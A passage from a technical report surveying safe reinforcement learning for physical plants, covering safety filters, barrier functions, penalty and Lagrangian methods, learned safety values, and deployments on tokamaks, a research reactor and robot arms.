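- The filter is perfect. It blocks every action that could take the plant out of the largest safe set, and no others.
- Every training episode starts in that set.
- The plant, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
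- The same filter stays in place after training.

If the learning algorithm converges when run on the filtered plant, the resulting policy, applied through the filter, achieves the same return as the best policy that never breaks the limits. The proof compares a Bellman equation that maximizes over safe actions only with one that maximizes over all actions, each passed through the filter. Because the filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, both equations maximize over the same set of effective actions, and their optimal values are equal.

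On the example plant, a perfect filter replaces high power with low power in Hot, and the value of Normal stays at 16.90. But the learner learns the same value for both actions in Hot, as it did when the log left out the operator's corrections. If someone removes the filter after training, the policy may trip the plant, so the last condition matters as much as the others.

An imperfect filter that also blocked high power in Normal would reduce the value from 16.90 to 10. The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. If high power in Hot gave a reward of 31 whenever the plant did not trip, a policy that accepted trips would be worth 17.66 from Normal, while the filtered policy would still be worth 16.90 because the filter is designed to give up reward that requires risking a trip.

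Oh and colleagues tested the result on the two car tasks. Before passing an action, the filter simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback controller to check whether the car could still stop safely. There were no violations in five training runs per task, and final rewards were at least as high as without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of the safe set, allowed some violations, but fewer than with no filter.

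These results are good, but the filter's model was essentially perfect because its predictions came from the simulator the car drove in. The fallback controller had also trained for two million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks themselves. The violation count excludes that earlier training, which would be a serious omission if the controller had trained on a real car.

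### Learning the model and the safety test together

Two methods from 2026 need less of this prior knowledge. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeCARL, which starts with a rough model and a given barrier function, then learns a correction to the model and a margin for its remaining error. At each step, SafeCARL compares the predicted result of the barrier test with the observed one and sets the margin so that about 98% of errors should fall within it.

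The tests used a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In the initial cart-pole model, the cart was 50% too heavy and the pole had half its true mass. The quadrotor model was 20% too light and did not include wind. The table shows the share of 100 repetitions in which the plant stayed in the safe set throughout training.

| Plant | No barrier test | Barrier test without margin | Barrier test with learned margin |
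|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle column shows the results when an engineer treats a learned model as exact. The violations were slight. For the cart-pole, the lowest barrier value averaged −0.013, where the centre of the safe set has the value 1. A small margin was therefore enough to prevent nearly all of them. But the margin is based on past errors, and the next error could be larger if the plant enters a new region.

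*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns the model, the filter and the policy together. It needs only initial data and a definition of failure. It trains the filter on transitions predicted by the model and penalises it when these lead to a failure state or a region where the models in an ensemble disagree. The policy then acts on the plant through this filter. New data enlarge the region where the model is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

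In simulation, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs on a cart-pole task. On that task and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods. It earned at least as much reward as the other safe methods, but less than a model-based method without safety measures. On the walker, the reliable region expanded slowly and performance stagnated.

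The comparison leaves out failures during initial data collection. Eisele and colleagues also state that safety carries over to the plant only where the model is accurate. If the models in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, the filter will treat a dangerous region as reliable. A hundredfold reduction in failures is a large benefit for a walking robot in a laboratory, but even one failure per run would rule the method out for a reactor.

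### Caution, safe starts and scale

The designs with stronger guarantees are more conservative. They plan for the worst case within the error bound, however unlikely, so a loose bound can leave the learner with almost nothing to try. The filter can also make the data less informative. If the learner on the barrier plant keeps requesting 1 near the limit, the input is always 1.9 − 2x, and it may be impossible to determine the gain from records made under such fixed feedback, as with the reactor's log. Varying the input among the allowed values avoids this.

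A safe start is harder to replace. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general without prior assumptions. The unstable reactor has no obvious safe state, unlike a hanging pendulum or a parked car, but its old feedback u = −1.2x can serve as the backup. This feedback halves each deviation and keeps the heater within its limits for deviations up to about 0.83 degrees, which gives an initial safe set if disturbances are small.

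That still doesn't allow any experiments, because the log is consistent with any value of b. But if b is at most 0.6 according to the heater's data sheet, every permitted setting moves the reactor at most 0.6 degrees from its target, apart from disturbances, and the old controller can bring it back.

For large plants, methods that come with a safety proof often need too much computation to run. The grid in Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm grows as quickly as the one in reachability analysis. Neural networks can replace the grid, but their approximation errors usually void the guarantee. Predictive filters avoid the grid by planning online, which means solving an optimisation problem within each control period. This is a standard problem that a computer can solve reliably when the plant and its limits are linear, but when the plant is nonlinear, the solver may miss a plan that exists.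 Choosing a model in which the input has a linear effect can shorten the solving time. In Zhou and colleagues' cart-pole filter, this cut the average from 2.51 milliseconds to 0.38.

### Guarantees with a probability

Some of these guarantees hold with a stated probability, but what that probability means varies. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem, the plant has fixed but unknown parameters and no random disturbances. A probability of 99% means a 1% chance that the error bound is wrong. That 1% covers the whole life of the plant, because running the plant for longer adds no risk if the bound is right.

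If random disturbances have no upper limit, a large enough one can push the plant out of any bounded safe set. Eisele and colleagues therefore define safety over a finite number of steps. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) do the same in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they learn a model and a barrier function together. Their method uses a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the learner can recognise some hazards before reaching them.

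Kaypak and colleagues also bound the probability of leaving the safe set. Suppose the barrier value lies between −1 and 1, starts at 0.5, doesn't fall on average, and varies with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 per step. An earlier theorem that uses only the barrier's range limits the probability of leaving the safe set within 100 steps to about 40%. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution and the plant and barrier respond smoothly to them, their bound is about 0.09%.

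The improvement comes entirely from an assumption about how rare large disturbances are, and that assumption is hard to check from the records of a plant that has had few of them. The bound also requires the real plant to satisfy the barrier condition, but the controller can enforce that condition only in the learned model.

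## How far can safety be secured without a model?

A model-based safety filter needs a description of the plant and a bound on that description's error, and engineers often have neither. Model-free methods instead learn from examples which actions are dangerous. They can produce a final controller that rarely breaks its limits, and in one recent case they produced a filter that an engineer can check by proof. But all of these methods need failures to occur so that they can learn from them.

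### Penalties in the reward

The simplest protection is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the plant breaks a limit, like the −100 for a trip on the example plant. Choosing the penalty's size is hard. If p is the chance that high power in Hot trips the plant, the penalty deters the learner only if it is larger than about 0.38/p − 16.6.

| Chance of a trip per step | Smallest penalty that deters high power in Hot |
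|---|---|
| 20% | none needed |
| 1% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 363 |
| 0.01% | 3,776 |

When the probability of a trip is 20%, the learner needs no penalty because a trip ends all future rewards. Rarer hazards need larger penalties. To set the penalty, the engineer has to know the trip probability, which a Q-table doesn't store.

Delay has a similar effect. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider plants without randomness in which failure can become unavoidable some steps before it happens, as for a car that can no longer stop. The learner receives −C on every step after a failure, for ever. If failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable, a large enough C satisfies

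C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, C must exceed 0.87 when H is 10 and 192 when H is 50. An engineer can't work out H without knowing how the plant moves. Thomas and colleagues therefore learn a model and apply the penalty to imagined crashes.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that for plants without randomness, some finite penalty is always enough for safety, and any larger one also works. But they warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble. In Normal, high and low power differ in value by only 0.69. A neural network with an error of 0.1% of a 3,776-point penalty is off by 3.8, enough to hide that difference.

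*From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty on a simulated car that had to reach a target among four obstacles. The penalty raised the share of runs without a violation from 71% to 82%, but the total squared distance from the target rose almost fivefold, and some runs never reached the target.

### Constrained decision processes and the Lagrange multiplier

In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_r(π) whose expected cost J_c(π) stays within a budget d. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost, and solves

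min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J_r(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ] }

The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, measures its cost and then adjusts the price with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × [measured cost − d])

Adjusting the penalty weight during learning saves the engineer from guessing it in advance. But the weight rises only when unsafe behavior exceeds the allowed limit, so a learner that starts with a weight of zero has to exceed the limit before the penalty has any effect.

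For the seal on the example plant, the owner accepts up to a fifth of all steps in Hot, so each step in Hot has a cost of 1 and d is 0.2. Suppose the learner uses low power in Hot. Always using high power in Normal then gives an average reward of 5/3 per step and keeps the plant in Hot a third of the time, while always using low power gives 1 and never puts the plant in Hot. The two policies are equally good when λ is 2. The learner chooses high power when λ is below 2 and low power when it is above 2.

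If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, λ takes 150 updates to reach 2, and the plant is over budget during all of them. λ then moves up and down around 2, with the plant over budget for 60% of the updates and never hot for the other 40%, which gives a long-run average of exactly one fifth. Practical algorithms change the policy more gradually, and some damp these swings, but the budget still applies only to an average.

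Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve the problem. Costs are never negative, so λ can then only rise, and it rises only when there are violations. The algorithm therefore reaches a large enough penalty only by accumulating violations.

### How many violations happen during training?

OpenAI's Safety Gym made this kind of problem a standard test in 2019. Massiani and colleagues cite the Safety Gym finding that penalty methods did better than constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method designed for constraints. Nobody maintains Safety Gym any longer, but its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, includes all of its tasks.

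*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) used the successor to measure cost both throughout training and at the end. The table shows one of the easier tasks, where a simple simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each method trained for five million steps.

| Method | Final reward per episode | Final cost per episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
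|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| CPO, budget 25 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| CVPO, budget 25 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 29.6 |
| SafeDreamer (model-based) | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| SPOWL (model-based) | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| TD-MPC2 (model-based, ignores safety) | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 |

PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the model-free method PPO, ended training with a policy that met its cost budget of 25, but it had accumulated about 180,000 units of cost by then. With a budget of 2, it incurred less cost during training, but its final policy exceeded the budget almost sevenfold.

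Latyshev and colleagues propose SPOWL, which learns a model and switches between planning with it and following a cautious policy. Its training cost was the lowest in this task but still about 66,000 units, and they acknowledge that violations may occur early in training. Here, a learned model reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

### Learning the worst future margin

Penalties and multipliers both let enough reward outweigh a failure. A learned safety value prevents this by ignoring reward and keeping track only of the worst moment to come. Let g(s) be the margin to the limit, positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For a plant without randomness, the safety value of an action is

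Q(s, a) = min { g(s), max Q(s′, a′) }

The minimum replaces the sum of rewards in the ordinary Bellman equation, but the maximum is still taken over the actions available in the next state. If Q(s, a) is positive, the plant can stay within its limit forever after taking action a.

Suppose a car is 5 metres from a line it must not cross, moving at 3 metres per step. Braking lowers its speed by 1 before it moves. If it brakes now and keeps braking, it stops 2 metres short of the line, so the safety value of braking is 2. If it keeps its speed for one step and then brakes, it stops 1 metre past the line, so the safety value of keeping its speed is −1.

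He and colleagues learn such values, with the signs reversed, from recorded transitions. Unlike a trip penalty, the margin gives the learner information before anything goes wrong. A table can learn the value 2 from a car that always brakes in time, but it can learn the −1 only from a car that crosses the line.

The equation has a technical flaw, which is that it can have many solutions. For a parked car 2 metres from the line, it reduces to Q = min(2, Q), which is true of 2, 1 and −5 alike. If the entry starts at −5, it stays there. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version that dates from 2019. Without disturbances it is

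Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max Q(s′, a′) }

This has a single solution, and each full round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The parked car's value now rises from −5 to −4.3 and eventually approaches 2.

Discounting can give the safety value the wrong sign. For the moving car that keeps its speed, the exact value is −1. The discounted value is −0.90 when γ is 0.99, −0.05 when γ is 0.9 and +0.81 when γ is 0.8. With γ at 0.8, a filter would allow an action after which the car can no longer stop in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) notes that the discounted equation approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different equation intended to keep the exact meaning.

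Random failures cause another error. Suppose the margins on the example plant are 2 in Normal, 1 in Hot and −1 in Tripped. Averaging over the next states gives high power in Hot a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so it looks safe despite a 20% chance of a trip. Rao and colleagues guard against disturbances by letting an opponent choose the worst one. If the opponent can cause a trip, the value becomes negative, which correctly marks the action as unsafe. But training then needs an opponent that can trip the plant at will, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

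Their method, JointSAC, uses the safety value to cap the ordinary value of each action. In 11 simulated tasks with such an opponent, its average cost after training never exceeded 0.03 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost budget of zero, averaged 153 in one running task. The spread between its five training runs implies that one run caused nearly all of that cost, so an engineer who trained the controller once could easily have missed the problem. JointSAC's safety proof applies when values are stored in tables, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

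### A safety filter learned by Q-learning

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, get a safety test from ordinary Q-learning by changing the reward:

- While the plant stays within its limits, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the distance to the unsafe region.
- If the plant enters the unsafe region at step t, the reward is −1 / (γᵗ (1 − γ)).
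- For steps that start and end in the unsafe region, the reward is −1.

The penalty grows with t exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it. With γ at 0.9, it is about 29 at step 10 and 1,940 at step 50, but both are worth −10 when discounted to the start of the episode. The rewards collected before the failure, discounted in the same way, add up to less than 10. The engineer therefore no longer needs to know H, because a state from which failure is unavoidable has a negative value however long the failure takes, while a safe state has a positive one.

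The state must include the time, though, and episodes must have a maximum length. With γ at 0.99, the penalty at step 10,000 would have 46 digits.

The filter passes an action if its Q-value is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q-value. Sue and colleagues prove that a threshold of 0 keeps the plant safe if the Q-values are exact. In practice, they raise the threshold to make the filter more cautious, because learned Q-values aren't exact.

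The first test used a double integrator, an object that a limited force pushes along a line. At a threshold of 0, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the true one. The second test used a simulated car whose shortest route to its goal led through a forbidden circle. A parameter search put the threshold at 67.38, far from the theoretical 0.

| Method for the simulated car | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
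|---|---|---|
| Task policy without protection | 46.4 | 2% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 86% |
| Large penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |

Among the three methods that had no violations, the filter had the highest return. It also worked with four policies that had not trained alongside it. Three of them, including one that acted at random, had no violations, and the fourth completed 98.8% of its episodes safely.

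The last test used a real silicone limb, which bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the bend within 30 degrees while the limb followed a fixed sequence of commands. It succeeded only with the threshold at 90, a setting Sue and colleagues describe as very conservative.

Sue and colleagues trained the filter with a deep Q-network in a simulator, not on the limb itself. They had fitted the simulator to recordings of the limb's response to random commands. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted bend. In this report's terms, they used system identification followed by model-free learning inside the model.

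### A learned filter with a certificate

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from the predictive safety filter. For a linear plant, the filter searches for a safe plan by solving a small optimisation problem with linear inequalities. An engineer would normally calculate these inequalities from the plant's matrices A and B, but Yin and colleagues learn them by trial and error with PPO.

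The reward penalises violations and changes to the requested input, and gives a bonus for leaving the input almost unchanged. It also gives a bonus for every step survived and a penalty for ending early, because the learner might otherwise end an episode quickly to escape further penalties.

The table shows the share of steps in violation on a simulated cart-pole, where noise pushed the requested inputs towards unsafe values.

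| Filter | Balancing, noise 5 | Balancing, noise 8 | Tracking, noise 5 | Tracking, noise 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 85% | 23% | 97% |
| Predictive filter with a model | 0% | no plan found | 68% | no plan found |
| Ordinary neural network | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Learned predictive filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The learned filter also needed about 36 times less computation per step than the filter with a model. The comparison puts the filter with a model at a disadvantage, because its model was a linear approximation of a nonlinear plant. On a system of four water tanks, the filter with a model had no violations either, and at the highest noise level it changed the requested inputs less than the learned filter did.

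Because the learned filter is still an optimisation problem with linear inequalities, an engineer can try to prove it safe after training. This means finding the worst combination of a state in the safe set and a requested input. If even that combination leads to a next state inside the set, the plant never leaves it. An exact search is difficult, so Yin and colleagues suggest computing a bound on the worst case. This test is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that fails it may still be safe.

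The certificate assumes that:

- the plant is linear, with known matrices A and B, and has no disturbances
- the safe set has flat sides
- the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly, although the fast version stops after about ten iterations

The filter can learn without A and B, but proving that it is safe requires them. Suppose the reactor must stay within 2 degrees of its target, and a learned filter allows an input of at most −0.5 when the reactor is 2 degrees too hot. With a = 1.1 and b = 0.5, the next deviation is at most 1.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.95 degrees. If b is really 0.3, the deviation can reach 2.05 degrees, which exceeds the limit. Yin and colleagues leave uncertainty about the plant to future work, and the certificate does not cover their cart-pole because it is nonlinear.

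### Where the failures came from

In all these tests, the learners' training failures happened in simulators. Yin and colleagues trained their filter on simulated plants, and Rao and colleagues did the same with JointSAC. He and colleagues drew a million random combinations of state and action from a region that extended beyond the car's limits and included its obstacles. Nobody could collect such data with a real car. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting samples will inevitably violate the limits and suggest using a simulator, but the simulator's errors then become a problem again.

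Training the same algorithms on the plant causes real failures. Searching for the filter's threshold causes more, because a team can only discover that a threshold is too low when the filter fails.

Two methods partly avoid this problem. An algorithm can learn safety values off-policy, so a team can use records of past accidents, perhaps from a similar plant. The records must include the dangerous actions, because otherwise the learner has no data on them. The team can also set a training limit well short of the point of damage. A soft limb, for example, may cross a 30-degree limit unharmed, and the learner still finds out which actions lead there. This works only if damage begins well beyond the training limit and the plant can recover after crossing it.

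### The case for learning without a model

Even when training uses a simulator, these methods need less from it than most model-based filters do. The simulator only has to produce a next state for each action, and need not be linear or simple enough for a computer to solve a planning problem within each control period. Sue and colleagues consider an exact formula for their silicone limb intractable because the limb heats, cools and stretches in complicated ways, but random commands and a fitted simulator were enough to train a working filter.

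Learning safety values directly also avoids guarantees that rest on a wrong model. He et al. compared their learned filter with one that used a neural network model of the same simulated car. When the controller ignored obstacles, the model-based filter kept the car safe in only 79% of runs, even though the model's average prediction error was very small. The directly learned filter kept it safe in 100%. He et al. think that errors in the model and in the barrier function added up.

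This is good evidence against trusting an identified model without an error bound. It is weaker evidence against filters that allow for model error. The rival filter was also trained to look only 20 steps, or one second, ahead. The directly learned filter has no error bound either. He et al. prove that their filter tolerates learning errors if it learns from a known barrier function or a safe expert controller, but the proof does not cover the version learned by reinforcement learning, which reached 100%.

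Banker and Mesbah (2025), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*, propose a controller that keeps an explicit model of the plant and its limits. Model-free learning adjusts the controller to make up for the model's errors. The engineer can put known hazards into the model before training starts.

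## What has been done on real machines?

Most teams that have applied reinforcement learning to an expensive machine trained the controller in a simulator or on old records, then stopped updating it before letting it control the machine. Learning on the hardware is most common with robot arms, where a person can watch and take over. Most of the controllers described here come from model-free algorithms, but many of those algorithms learned inside a model of the plant.

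### From a simulator to a fusion device

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The plasma can move and change shape within milliseconds. Conventional controllers combine several feedback loops with a real-time estimate of the plasma's shape, and changing the target shape takes a lot of engineering work.

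Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these loops with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, used an actor-critic algorithm. Its training data came from a simulator that solves the physical equations of the plasma. Training had seven steps:

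1. Turn the goal into a reward. Each quantity, such as the plasma's current or the position of its edge, gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward combines the scores.
2. Make the simulator resemble the hardware. The team added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets based on TCV data.
3. Vary what nobody can measure directly. Each simulated experiment starts with new values for the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current profile, drawn from ranges found in past experiments. The controller doesn't receive these values, so it has to cope with all of them.
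4. End the simulation with a large negative reward if the plasma breaks an operating limit or enters a region where the team knows the simulator is inaccurate.
5. Train the controller. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, this generally took one to three days.
6. Fix the policy. The team removed the random exploration and compiled the network to run within 50 microseconds.
7. Hand over on the tokamak. A conventional controller creates the plasma and passes control to the network at a set time.

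Degrave and colleagues wanted to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. In an experiment of about one second, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The same method stabilised a tall plasma whose vertical instability grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. It also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout the experiments.

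The results were impressive for a controller that had never run on the machine, but some quantities still settled slightly off target. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback. They changed the training to bring those quantities closer to target and to learn new tasks faster, then tested the new controllers on TCV.

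Step 4 guards against model exploitation, but only in the inaccurate regions that the team already knew about. Step 3 also has limits, as the reactor example shows. In a simulator with a at 1.1 and b fixed at 0.5, the one-step gain of −2.2 looks ideal. If b is really 1, that gain multiplies each deviation by 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1, so the temperature swings further at every step. Drawing b from 0.3 to 1.2 during training would reveal the problem, but drawing it from 0.4 to 0.8 would not, because the gain works well throughout that range.

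Varying the parameters is also weaker than robust design, because reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward over the simulated plants rather than the reward on the worst one. A failure on a rare combination of parameter values may therefore have little effect on training.

### A gap between simulator and plant

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, faced this gap on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They trained controllers in a simulator with soft actor-critic, the model-free method that Zheng and colleagues ran directly on a soft arm. Training used about 500,000 one-millisecond steps, or roughly eight minutes of simulated plasma. The longer of their first two tests on the tokamak lasted three seconds. Collecting that much training data on the machine would have taken about 170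 tests of that length, starting with an untrained controller.

The team trained the first controllers on simulated plasmas with starting temperatures of 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts at the centre. These plasmas had no added heating and cooled during each episode, so the controllers trained mostly at low pressure. On the tokamak, one controller was used with more heating than in the experiment it had trained on. It held the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall.

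The team then changed the simulator to hold temperature and density profiles constant during each episode, at levels scaled from real measurements. The new controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the centre. The height of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, was typically off by about 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this error to currents near the plasma's edge that the training did not control. The two series also used different reference experiments and sets of sensors, so the new simulator settings may not explain the whole improvement.

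The team tested on the machine in stages, taking over only near the end of each plasma shot so that a failure would not spoil other researchers' work. In the first test, which lasted half a second, a conventional controller continued to stabilise the plasma vertically. The team then extended the test to three seconds and switched that controller off partway through.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any state outside the training range as a fault and activate its protection systems. This is sensible, but the plant would have to detect when it had left that range. In this case, the range depends on the plasma's temperature and pressure, which the team says are rarely available in real time.

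### Five experiments with PACMAN

Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built a framework, PACMAN, to run several learned components together on DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with it. The work later appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

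PACMAN checks the measurements, runs the trained models, passes their outputs to controllers and limits the resulting commands, but does no learning itself. The table shows what the learned component did in each experiment.

| What the experiment controlled or predicted | Learned component | Where the commands came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and heat-insulating layers in the plasma | A policy trained with reinforcement learning | The policy set the heating powers |
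| Tearing modes, which are instabilities in the magnetic field | A network that predicts their probability | A fixed rule redirected one microwave beam at 10% probability, a second at 20%, and so on |
| Bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | A network that predicts them | A separate controller used the prediction |
| Waves driven by fast particles | A network that detects them | A simple feedback rule adjusted the heating beams |
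| Density and rotation | A network that converts measurements into a form with linear dynamics | Model predictive control chose the heating, torque and gas |

Only the first experiment used reinforcement learning to choose commands. The team trained the policy beforehand in RAPTOR, a plasma simulator. The last experiment was model-based because its controller planned with learned dynamics.

None of the five systems learned during a plasma shot. Operators can load new weights for the wave detector during an experimental session and retrain it between sessions. Rothstein and colleagues say retraining within a shot is possible in principle but that they have not implemented it.

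Retraining between sessions is still fairly quick. In gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), Rothstein says a team that can install a model in a week can install a retrained version the week after. These repeated rounds of offline learning give engineers time to test each version, but each version also carries the risks of a first deployment.

gHale writes that the reinforcement learning model took complete control of the heating systems. It did choose the heating powers, but PACMAN enforced fixed minimum and maximum values, and lower-level software had limits of its own. If a controller's measurements contain an error, PACMAN makes it issue no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, neither goes through.

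These are limits on commands, and they give less protection than a safety filter because a plant can get out of control while every command stays within its limits. The reactor does this above 5 degrees. Issuing no command can also be dangerous on an unstable plant. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can be worse than issuing a bad one, and suggest that a future version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead.

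### A research reactor

A reinforcement learning model has also adjusted the power of a very small nuclear reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop to adjust the power from Idaho, then added a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics.

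The system moved an auxiliary control rod to reduce small fluctuations in power. The reactor's own safety systems could override it at any time. The announcement does not explain how the team trained the model or whether the model continued to learn during the test, so the demonstration is evidence that a learned controller can work on a reactor, but not that it can learn while operating there.

### Robot arms that learn on the hardware

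In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used their system, HIL-SERL, to train real robot arms directly. The tasks included assembling parts of a computer and a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The arms reached near-perfect success on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

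The system starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and uses an off-policy, model-free algorithm. Each update draws equally from a buffer of demonstrations and a buffer of the robot's own experience. The reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. For tasks that need a gripper, a deep Q-network learns when to open and close it, so a version of Q-learning has learned online on a real machine.

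To protect the equipment, an operator watched the training and could take over with a hand controller. For tasks involving contact, a lower-level controller also made the arm behave like a spring attached to its target position, and limited how far away that target could be. For example, if the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most 1 centimetre away, the arm presses on a fixed object with a steady force of at most 10 newtons. This limit holds whatever action the learner chooses, and setting it requires no model of the task.

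The operator's corrections also became training data. This suits an off-policy learner, as the work on interruptions showed, if the buffer records the action the robot actually received. However, if the operator always steps in before a collision, the buffer contains no collisions. The reward also doesn't penalise collisions unless they prevent the robot from finishing the task. A policy that works well under supervision may have learned little about the accidents that the supervisor prevented.

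Later systems reduce the operator's work. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a method called PACT on five real tasks. Compared with an existing human-in-the-loop method, PACT reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%, raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%, and shortened training from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes.

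Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, went further by automating most of the corrections. Their system chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that is still learning
- a correction that steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration
- a program for the task, which combines ready-made movements with estimates of where the objects are

A double deep Q-network learns which of the three should be in control. From time to time, the system also runs the learning policy without help to test how good it has become.

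The team compared four methods on one robot arm across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. AutoSERL takes its corrections from a single demonstration, while the original UniIntervene uses a recovery policy learned in advance. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
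| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Training with UniIntervene++ took 29 to 131 minutes per task. In the longest run, which involved moving a ring, a person controlled the arm for a total of about 24 seconds.

Automated or human corrections still controlled the arm for 56% of training steps on average. On the ring and towel tasks, the success rate was 0% when the robot learned without any assistance, and also when it learned without the task program. Removing only the path correction left success rates of 50% on the ring task and 47% on the towel task. The engineers' knowledge of the task was therefore essential, even though the learning algorithm was model-free.

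The remaining human takeovers mostly came early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. A real plant would also be in most danger then. Lin and colleagues kept human override and limits on the robot's actions throughout, but their main measures, task success and human control, don't count collisions or damage. After training, the robot still failed in 31 of 300 test episodes, which is acceptable for folding towels in a laboratory but would be very poor for a safety-critical plant.

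### Controllers learned from historical records

Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's database of past experiments but decided against it, because the records might not be varied enough and there were few or none for new plasma shapes. They also point out that collecting useful data requires already having a good policy.

A later project on DIII-D did learn from records. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) fitted a neural network to past experiments to predict tearing modes, then used it as a simulator to train a controller. According to Freethink's *AI solves huge problem holding back fusion power*, the system could predict the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it. On the tokamak, the controller kept the predicted risk below a chosen threshold.

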